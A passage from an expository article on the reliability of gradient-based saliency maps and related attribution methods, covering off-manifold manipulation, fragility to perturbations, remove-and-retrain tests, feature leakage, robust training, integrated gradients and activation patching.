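The upright and tilted classifiers gave the same output for every real input but had different gradients. Unlike the softmax argument, this problem affects loss gradients too. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which both inputs vary. A model forecasts the next value of a series from the previous two, x₁ and x₂, and in all real data x₂ = δx₁ for some fixed number δ. Compare two models, where β and γ are also fixed numbers:

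- model A = βx₂
- model B = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero for every real input, so the two models always make the same forecast. But the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 in model A and −γδ in model B. In the paper's experiment, the gradient method scored the importance of x₁ as 0.00 in model A and 0.25 in model B. Integrated gradients and a Shapley method also scored x₁ differently in the two models, giving it 0.20 in model B.

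The paper concludes that models which agree on all real data should receive identical explanations. This is reasonable for dependence on the inputs that occur, but it means that models using different features can receive the same explanation. A third model, βδx₁, makes the same forecasts on real data and never uses x₂, yet the rule gives it the same explanation as model A, which never uses x₁. When two features carry exactly the same information, we can't tell from real data which of them a model relies on. The rule is also wrong for anyone worried about attacks, who needs to know that model B responds to changes that don't affect model A.

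Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space. For any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same output on the whole manifold but has a gradient close to the target map. If the map's entries are scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the gradient and the map is at most d/D. For CIFAR-10, if pictures vary in 32 of 3,072 directions, this bound is about 0.01.

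Their main example is a bank that decides on loans with weights of 0.9 for the applicant's gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. The gradient now suggests that the bank relies on finances, although its decisions still depend mainly on gender.

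The team did the same to image classifiers by training copies to match the original's outputs but show the number 42 in their maps. The copies' maps closely resembled the target, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) similarly moved language models' large gradients to words such as "the" or to the first word of the input.

These manipulations are deliberate, but ordinary training can also leave arbitrary components in the gradient, because weights left over from a network's random start add to it in directions in which the training data don't vary. Consistent with this, Anders and colleagues found that maps looked less noisy after they removed the off-manifold part of the gradient, and that the maps of original and manipulated models then looked alike. Their method requires estimating the manifold around each picture. It took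 about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and the team considered ImageNet a challenge for future work. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proposes judging maps by how well they align with the manifold, and reports that the alignment is imperfect in current models.

Plain gradients do pass one test that some other saliency maps fail. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, subtracted 1 from every pixel of the MNIST digits and adjusted the first layer so that the network's outputs stayed the same. The gradient maps did not change, but maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value did.

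### An invisible change can redraw the map

The map can also change when the model stays the same and the picture hardly changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small perturbations that would alter a saliency map but not the predicted label. Like the attacks used in adversarial training, theirs take many small steps within an L-infinity bound, but each step increases the map's difference from the original. One version dims the pixels that were brightest in the original map, another moves the map's centre as far as possible, and a third moves the brightness to a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck, while the network still predicted "trailer truck".

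The team tested 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. Even random noise that moved each value up or down by 8 steps out of 255 left less than 30% overlap between the map's 1,000 brightest pixels before and after. Deliberate attacks changed the map far more, yet none of them changed the label, and confidence hardly changed. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made a map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extended this kind of attack to vision-language models.

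The overlap figure for random noise makes the maps look more unstable than they are. If every bright spot moved by one pixel, the overlap could drop to almost nothing even though the map would look the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that deliberate attacks substantially changed the overall shape of the maps but random noise did not. People can often see perturbations of 8/255, so not all of these changes are invisible.

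The cause is curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes from one input to the next. For a small perturbation δ,

gradient at (x + δ) − gradient at x ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the table of the output's second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero and the map never changes. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within small regions and jumps between them. The simplest example is a model that outputs the larger of two pixels:

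| Picture | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49) | 0.50 | (1, 0) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) |

Changing one pixel by 0.02 moves the whole map from the first pixel to the second but changes the output by only 0.01. The problem is worse in high dimensions because many tiny changes add up, as they do in ordinary attacks.

If curvature is the cause, robust networks should have steadier maps, because their loss is much flatter around each picture. *SAM* (2020) found that they do. When noise was added to pictures, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 36 times as high for robust classifiers as for standard ones. The ratio is so large partly because the standard classifiers' average was so low; it must have been below 0.03, since a correlation can't exceed 1. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) found steadier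 maps in adversarially trained models on small datasets, but the advantage disappeared on larger ones, so it is unclear how far robust training solves the problem.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the maps are still right about sensitivity. Each map describes how the network responds to tiny changes to its own picture, and the two maps differ because those responses differ. But reliance concerns a model's answers across many real pictures. Adding faint noise to one photograph can't change it, because the model and all the other pictures stay the same. So if the noise moves the brightest region from the truck to the cloud, at least one of the two maps doesn't show what the model relies on to recognise trucks.

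## What do tests with a known answer show about gradient maps?

Nobody knows exactly which pixels an ordinary network relies on, so a gradient map can't be checked directly against a correct answer. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew what mattered to a model would not need the map. Researchers have tried to get around this by deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring the loss of accuracy. They have also built artificial images in which they choose which part carries the information.

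### Removing pixels and retraining

The simplest deletion test blanks out the highest-ranked pixels and gives the altered pictures to the same network. But a network can fail on such pictures just because it has never seen anything like them. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 points lost were due to the pictures being unfamiliar rather than to missing information.

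Their own test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), allows for this:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. The share replaced ranges from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Repeat with five new networks.

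If a map ranks pixels well, removing the top ones should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed, and lower accuracy indicates a better map.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| By an edge filter, which uses no network | 65.94% |
| By the gradient | 66.75% |
| By integrated gradients | 68.20% |
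| By the squared gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the picture | 11.09% |
| By the variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that the gradient ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. The gap was much wider on bird photographs, where accuracy was 56.08% after removing the highest-ranked pixels and 38.12% after removing random ones.

The worse-than-random result came from rankings that kept the gradient's sign, putting the most positive values first and the most negative last. Saliency maps usually drop the sign, so the more relevant test for them is the squared gradient, which ranks pixels by size alone. It did only slightly better than random.

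### Why gradients pass a different test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, first cumulatively from the output layer down, then in single layers while the others kept their trained weights. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

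Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backprop, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers the team randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge filter.

The same experiments show why looking at a map is a poor way to judge it. Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value still showed the outline of a bird after the team randomised several blocks of layers. The outline came from the picture, so it would appear whether or not the network had learned anything about birds.

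Plain gradients pass this test and do badly in ROAR. The two results don't conflict, because a map can depend on the model, which is what this test checks, and still rank the pixels wrongly. In the earlier model f = x₁ + 100x₂, x₂ is 0 in all real data. The model's gradient is its weights, so randomising the weights changes the map, and the gradient passes the randomisation check. But the map ranks x₂ first, even though deleting x₂ from all the data before retraining wouldn't reduce accuracy.

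The result of the randomisation check also depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on pictures that contain several objects, only one of which decides the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed, and the example maps highlighted the deciding object. So the check alone gives no firm reason to prefer plain gradients.

### What does retraining measure?

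ROAR's main weakness is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the map describes the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

Their own demonstration shows how ROAR can fail to detect features that a model relies on. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the 12 without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they reached the four informative features. They concluded that ROAR had correctly exposed a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, so a model could use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Such a model would rely on the 12, but ROAR wouldn't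 detect this, because a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four alone.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simpler case, in which a picture has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. If a bad model uses only the second pixel, a correct map of that model ranks the second pixel first. Removing that pixel doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. A fixed map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect score, though it contains no information about the model.

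The shape of the removed area matters too. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each picture in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, without using a map to choose what to remove. The retrained network reached 61.95% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5.33% when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

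Blurry maps have an advantage because they remove larger patches. The team blurred maps slightly, without using the picture or the network, and made 81 comparisons across three collections of pictures. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant. Other researchers designed ROAD to fix a different fault, which is that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also pointed out this problem.

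These criticisms weaken some ROAR results more than others. When squared gradients are averaged over noisy copies, the highest-ranked pixels tend to cover whole objects, so part of that method's very large advantage may come from the shape of the removed region. Removing pixels by plain gradient and removing them at random both leave scattered gaps, so comparing those two is fairer. But a poor ROAR score doesn't prove that a map misdescribes the network it was computed from.

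### Comparing the brightest pixels with the darkest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, set out to test one assumption directly. The assumption is that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the model's prediction than pixels with smaller ones. ROAR removes only the highest-ranked pixels, so it never compares them with the lowest-ranked. Their measure, DiffROAR, does:

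DiffROAR = accuracy after keeping only the top k% of pixels − accuracy after keeping only the bottom k%

Each accuracy comes from a new network, trained and tested on pictures in which all the other pixels are set to zero. The score is positive if the pixels with the largest gradients contain more usable information about the class than those with the smallest, and negative if they contain less. A random ranking scores zero on average.

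The team ranked pixels by the size of the logit gradient in four image datasets. These included SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet pictures grouped into ten broad classes).

| Data and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and higher |
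| Fashion-MNIST, two hidden layers | About the same as random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |

The negative scores are striking because they mean that, in standard ResNets, the brightest pixels on the map were less useful for telling the classes apart than the darkest ones. The assumption did hold for the standard networks trained on house numbers.

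Robust networks did better on all four collections. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels kept, they scored about 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard network, and a larger training budget raised the score further. The results hardly changed when the team used the loss gradient, retrained with other network designs, or replaced the hidden pixels with noise instead of zeros. Rankings that kept the gradient's sign failed for both standard and robust networks.

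The scores may be negative because standard networks' gradients tend to be larger in flat areas of an image, which contain little information about its class. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that tendency in a transformer rather than a ResNet, so this explanation is only a guess.

DiffROAR has some of ROAR's problems. It also assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The positions of the kept pixels might inflate the scores of robust networks in particular. If a map traces the outline of an object, the pattern of kept pixels shows that outline, and a retrained network could recognise the object from it. To avoid such doubts, the team then used pictures in which they controlled where the information was.

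### A digit and a block that means nothing

Each BlockMNIST picture consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, always contains a square with lines through it and gives no information about the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly. Setting every pixel in the null block to zero changed almost no predictions, so the networks did not rely on the block's contents.

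A map of what a network relies on should therefore be bright on the digit and dark on the null block. The gradient was large on both in the standard networks, but only on the digit in the robust networks. This held for a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the null block lit up because the digit appears there in other pictures, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they built a second collection in which the digit is always on top and retrained the networks. The null block then went dark, even in the standard networks. The null pattern hadn't changed, so it can't have caused the bright region on its own.

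Convolutional networks trained with the digit on top learned to detect digits only in the top block. When the team moved the digit to the bottom, the networks' accuracy was only about 55%, barely better than guessing. Small changes in the bottom block therefore had little effect on their outputs. The leakage would have returned if the networks had recognised a digit wherever it appeared.

In a sense, the standard networks' maps were right, because adding faint digit-like strokes to the null block would change the logit, and the gradient measures that effect. But the bright region doesn't show that the network used what was already there. The team similarly notes that the maps include the effects of changes that didn't happen, which can mislead anyone who uses them as explanations.

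*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reused BlockMNIST and found that integrated gradients also leak substantially into the null block, again in a highly accurate standard network.

### Why gradients leak

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The other blocks contain only faint noise.

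The network has one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU neurons. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, meaning one that gives its least certain training example the largest possible lead for a fixed size of weights. The theorem states that, if the noise is faint enough, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has these properties for every input:

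- It has the same non-zero length on each of the first d/2 blocks.
- It is zero on each of the last d/2 blocks.

So the map correctly leaves out the blocks that never matter, but it doesn't show which of the other blocks contains the pattern in this input.

The smallest example has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. A typical input is

(0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

with the label −1. The non-zero number can be in any of the first five places, and its sign is the label. The simplest classifier that works adds up the first five numbers, so its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for every input. The map marks five places equally, although four of them contain zeros.

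A linear classifier can't do any better, since its gradient is the same for every input. A network with a hidden layer could, but when the team trained one with 10,000 hidden neurons in the ordinary way, it also gave all five places equal weight. This experiment is a useful check because the theorem guarantees only that at least one max-margin classifier leaks, not that all do.

Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.35 removed the leakage, and the gradient was then large only at the non-zero number. This is because the adding classifier fails under that budget. An attacker can move the −1 to −0.65 and each of the four zeros to 0.35, so the sum becomes −0.65 + 1.4 = 0.75, which has the wrong sign. Any budget above 0.2 is enough to fool this classifier.

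Now suppose a classifier ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds up only the amounts by which the first five numbers go beyond that range. After the same attack, the −1 contributes −0.15 and the other four numbers contribute zero, so the answer stays correct. The gradient of this classifier is 1 at the non-zero number and 0 everywhere else. In this example, an attacker exploits the leaked gradients, so a network has to lose them to become robust.

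### Why do robust models' maps look like the picture?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues noted early on that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people, and Simran Kaur and colleagues later named these perceptually aligned gradients. The effect appears in networks made robust by several methods, not just adversarial training. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies how to reconstruct people's faces from face-recognition networks, reports that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

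Srinivas and colleagues explain the effect with their theorem that a gradient lies close to the data manifold exactly when the network responds relatively little to off-manifold changes. The proof needs only the linear approximation. Let g be the gradient, and let g_off be the part of it that points off the manifold. If we add tiny random noise with variance σ² to every pixel, the average squared change in the output is σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average squared change is σ²‖g_off‖². Therefore

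response to off-manifold noise / response to all noise = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The second pixel never varied in dataset A, so it was an off-manifold direction. Its share of the squared gradient norm is 100/101, or 99%, for the tilted two-pixel classifier, whose gradient is (1, 10), and zero for the upright classifier, whose gradient is (1, 0).

The theorem doesn't explain why robust training, which treats all directions alike, would favour off-manifold robustness. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it does so because the two kinds of robustness affect the classifier's output for real pictures differently. A penalty on ‖g‖² is the sum of penalties on the on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Reducing the tilted classifier's second weight from 10 to 0 lowers the squared length of the gradient from 101 to 1 without changing its output for any real picture. Then reducing the first weight from 1 to 0.5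 lowers the squared length by only another 0.75 and halves the lead in every picture. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first.

### Can a model be too robust?

This argument predicts that a strong enough penalty will eventually reduce the on-manifold part as well, at the expense of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-18 networks with several robustness methods at increasing strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. They found three regimes:

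- **Weak robustness:** The network is accurate, but it responds more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Its gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** The response to off-manifold noise has fallen below the response to on-manifold noise, which has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients look most like the picture. The name refers to the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier for the data.
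- **Excessive robustness:** The network has also become insensitive to on-manifold changes. Accuracy drops sharply, and the gradients look less like the picture again.

Small ImageNet pictures showed the same rise and fall, so more robustness doesn't always give a better map. A robust model's map needs checking against its accuracy.

The evidence for perceptual alignment has a gap, though. Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so the team compared each gradient with a diffusion model's gradient, which points towards more typical pictures. A close match indicates that a map has the structure of a natural picture, but it doesn't show that the map marks what the network relies on. The team also acknowledges that its argument about robust training is not a rigorous proof.

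A test with a known answer supports gradient maps more directly. The letter "A" was added to MNIST pictures as a distraction, and noise was put on either the letter or the digit. The robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. The standard network was also less sensitive to noise on the letter, but by a smaller margin.

Salvatore and colleagues took images that a network confidently assigns to a class and compared their main directions of variation with those of natural images. The two sets of directions matched no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. The images began as random noise, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns gradients at real pictures. But it suggests that robust networks may follow the manifold less closely away from real pictures.

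### Do clean maps come from the choice of attack?

The maps of robust networks are often sparse, with a few bright pixels and most others nearly black. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the norm that limits the attack during training. Training against L-infinity attacks acts roughly like a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm, and statisticians have long used L1 penalties to produce sparse solutions.

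Suppose that one pixel is 1 in cats and −1 in dogs, that another is 0.9 in cats and −0.9 in dogs, and that a linear classifier must classify every picture with a margin of 1. The weights with the smallest L1 norm are (1, 0), which ignore the second pixel. The weights with the smallest L2 norm are about (0.55, 0.50), which use both. The first classifier's gradient map would have one bright pixel and the second's would have two, although both classifiers fit the same data.

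Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They used a variant of adversarial training with weight decay, and let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the budget shrank to zero. In that limit, training produces a classifier that has the smallest combination of average gradient norm and complexity among the most accurate classifiers.

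In deeper networks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, L-infinity training lowered the gradient's L1 norm and raised its Hoyer sparsity, a measure that doesn't change if every gradient entry shrinks by the same factor. In further experiments, L2 training did not raise Hoyer sparsity. A sparse map may therefore partly reflect which attack the developers chose to defend against.

However, sparsity can't be the only reason robust networks do better. The robust networks in the BlockMNIST experiment were trained against L2 attacks, and their gradients still vanished from the null block.

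### When a map looks better than it is

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured how people react to these maps and how well the maps identify important pixels. They showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they trusted the network's answer based on the map. The ratings averaged 2.02 for standard networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones.

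Adversarial training hardly changed the maps' ROAD scores, for which higher is better. The score fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST, rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. People's trust rose by half even though there was little evidence that the maps had improved.

This challenges the large improvements that Shah and colleagues found but does not refute them. The ROAD test measured the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels and did not compare them with the lowest-ranked. The adversarially trained ImageNette network was also barely robust, with 12.2% accuracy under attack. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the score more clearly on two of the three collections, for example from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10.

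Bhusal and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training makes maps sparser and less sensitive to noise in the picture, but also found that the maps changed more relative to the change in the network's logits. That ratio is hard to interpret, since it can rise simply because a robust network's logits change less. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal activations raised the ROAD score on ImageNette to 0.19 and slightly raised people's trust, to 3.14. ROAD tends to favour smoother maps, so the higher score may not mean the map is more accurate.

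### A robust model's map explains the robust model

Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-removal test gives some support for training a robust copy of a network and using its cleaner map to explain the original. In that test, maps from gradient-penalised networks did better than the ordinary network's own map. Two networks trained on the same photographs rely on much of the same visible content, so one network's map can be a fair guide to what the other doesn't need.

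But the substitution fails for features that robust training removes. In dataset B, the tilted classifier relied partly on a second pixel that differed by only 0.02 between cats and dogs. An attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reverse that difference, so a classifier trained to resist such attacks would give the pixel no weight. Its gradient would be (1, 0), and its map would be clean and correct for that classifier. Anyone who used that map to explain the tilted classifier would wrongly conclude that the second pixel doesn't matter, when the tilted classifier relies on it in every picture.

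## What better evidence of reliance is there?

A gradient map takes one backward pass, and every improvement on it needs more computation, more data or more knowledge of what is in the pictures. The least demanding alternatives still use gradients. The stronger ones change the feature itself and measure how the model's answers change.

### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up to the output, so each product measures its pixel's contribution. The derivatives alone measure sensitivity. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the plain gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, because the product describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline, here zero.

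In the model f = x₁ + 100x₂, where x₂ is 0 in all real data, multiplying the gradient by the input gives x₂ a score of 100 × 0 = 0, as it should. But any pixel with a value of zero also gets a score of zero, even if it matters. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight the ball. Multiplying by the input also doesn't fix saturation, since a gradient of almost zero stays almost zero when multiplied by 1.

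### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that gradient maps look noisy because the derivatives change sharply between pictures that look the same, which is also the weakness that attacks on saliency maps exploit. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients g of n noisy copies of the picture:

SmoothGrad(x) = [g(x + noise₁) + … + g(x + noiseₙ)] / n

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies brought little further improvement. The team judged the maps by eye and, in a random sample of 200 pictures, found them consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients.

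Averaging makes the map depend less on the exact picture, but the map still measures sensitivity rather than reliance. The gradient of x₁ + 100x₂ is (1, 100) everywhere, so averaging leaves it unchanged. For tanh(10x₁) at x₁ = 1, noise of 20% of the range from −1 to 1 raises the expected gradient from almost zero to about 0.1, because a few copies land on the steep part of the curve. With 50 copies, though, it is more likely than not that none lands between −0.1 and 0.1, where the curve is steepest.

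The noise in a map may also accurately describe the network. Smilkov and colleagues left that possibility open, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain. If the scattered bright pixels are the ones an attacker could exploit, smoothing hides a real weakness.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline picture x′ to the actual picture x. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of pixel i as

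(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel's value.

For f = tanh(10x₁), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, this gives

1 × ∫₀¹ 10/cosh²(10α) dα = tanh(10) − tanh(0) ≈ 1

The gradient at the end of the path is almost zero, but the path crosses the steep part of the curve, so x₁ now gets credit for the whole output. If we add the noise term 0.001x₂ and set x₂ to 1, x₂ gets credit for only 0.001, so the ranking is now correct.

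The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a sum over m points replaces the integral, and completeness can be used to check that the sum is accurate. In the tanh example, ten evenly spaced points give 0.50 and a hundred give 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

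### The choice of baseline

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline in the tanh example is 0.5 instead of 0, the output hardly changes along the path and x₁ gets about 0.0001. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a score near zero, such as a black image. They point out that a score near zero isn't enough, because a photograph of a microscope can be adversarially perturbed to score zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the map would partly reflect the perturbation.

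Integrated gradients can be wrong about reliance even when the baseline is a black image. For example, the tilted classifier's lead for "cat" is (x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5). The second pixel is constant in dataset A and differs slightly between cats and dogs in dataset B. The table gives integrated gradients for a cat.

| Dataset and baseline | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| A, black image | 0.7 | 5.0 |
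| A, average real picture | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, black image | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| B, average real picture | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a black baseline, the method gives almost the same results for the two datasets, and the pixel that never varies in dataset A gets most of the credit. With the average real picture as the baseline, the method distinguishes them and gives the second pixel in dataset B exactly its third of the lead. The gradient is the same in all four rows, so the improvement comes from information about which values the pixel takes. Expected gradients, a related method, averages over many baselines and gives the same result here if those baselines are real pictures.

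The path itself is a further problem for deep networks. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which the network has probably never seen, but the network's gradient there still counts towards the map. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, object that the straight path treats features as independent. They route it along a known causal graph instead, so a gene can get credit for its effect on other genes. This can credit a feature that the model never uses, which is useful for biology but doesn't describe what the model relies on.

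The credit each input gets depends on the path. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. If x₁ rises first and x₂ afterwards, x₂ gets all the credit. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), methods that use other paths keep all the standard axioms except possibly symmetry, which requires equal credit for interchangeable inputs with equal values. Several proofs show that the axioms single out the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

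The axioms also don't guarantee a correct explanation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved that any method satisfying three common axioms equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to a model cause only small changes to its explanation, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's curvature times the number of inputs. All such methods therefore agree for a nearly linear model. For a standard image network, which is sharply curved and has thousands of inputs, the bound is too loose to be much use.

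Attributions can also be unstable. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that integrated gradients and Shapley values can change substantially after slight noise, the addition of redundant features or a minor model update. They score stability as 1/(1 + average change in the explanation). Stability is worth having, but it isn't evidence of reliance, because a fixed map that ignored the model would score a perfect 1.

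### Replacing the feature

The direct way to measure the effect of changing a feature is to change it, run the model again and compare the outputs. Gradient methods don't measure this effect directly, as *Robust Explainability* (2021) points out. The direct method needs a separate run for every feature, which takes a lot of computation for 150,528 pixel values but little for one suspected cue.

The replacement should be a value that the feature takes in real pictures. Blanking out a region with grey or black can change the answer just because the picture looks strange, as Hooker and colleagues found when they removed pixels without retraining. In dataset A, every real picture has the same second pixel, so a realistic replacement changes nothing. In dataset B, giving a cat the second pixel of a dog lowers the lead from 0.3 to 0.1. The answer is still "cat", so a test that counted only changed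 labels would miss the effect, and it is better to record the lead as well.

Replacing a feature realistically measures how much the model depends on it for inputs that occur, which is close to what reliance means here. But somebody has to decide what counts as the feature and produce a convincing picture without it. And if two features carry the same information, replacing one may have no effect because the model can still use the other.

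Retraining without the feature shows whether the task can be learned without it, not whether the original network relies on it. As with ROAR and DiffROAR, the result describes a new network. Retraining is most useful after a replacement test has found reliance. If a network trained without the feature does well on pictures that lack it, the original relied on a shortcut even though other evidence was available.

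### Swapping activations inside a transformer

Researchers also ask which components of a model a given answer depends on. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, contains attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Each of these components produces a list of numbers called its activation.

Activation patching is the equivalent of a realistic replacement:

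1. Run the model on an original input, such as "Anna and Ben went to the house. Ben gave a drink to", and record how far the logit for "Anna" exceeds the logit for "Ben".
2. Run it on a second input that calls for the other answer, such as the same text with the names exchanged, and save every component's activation.
3. Run the original input again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
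4. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

The new activation comes from a real input, so it is less artificial than zeros, although the combination of activations may still be one that never occurs. Each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a single backward pass:

estimated change = (saved activation − original activation) × derivative of the output with respect to the activation

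This is gradient times input with the second input as the baseline, and it fails in the same way. Suppose a component's activation h affects the output through tanh(10h), and h is 1 in the original run and −1 in the other. Patching changes the output by −2, but the estimate is about −0.00000016.

Patching can also miss several components that do the same job, because it tests them one at a time. Testing every combination of only 20 components would take about a million runs.

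### How well do gradients rank components?

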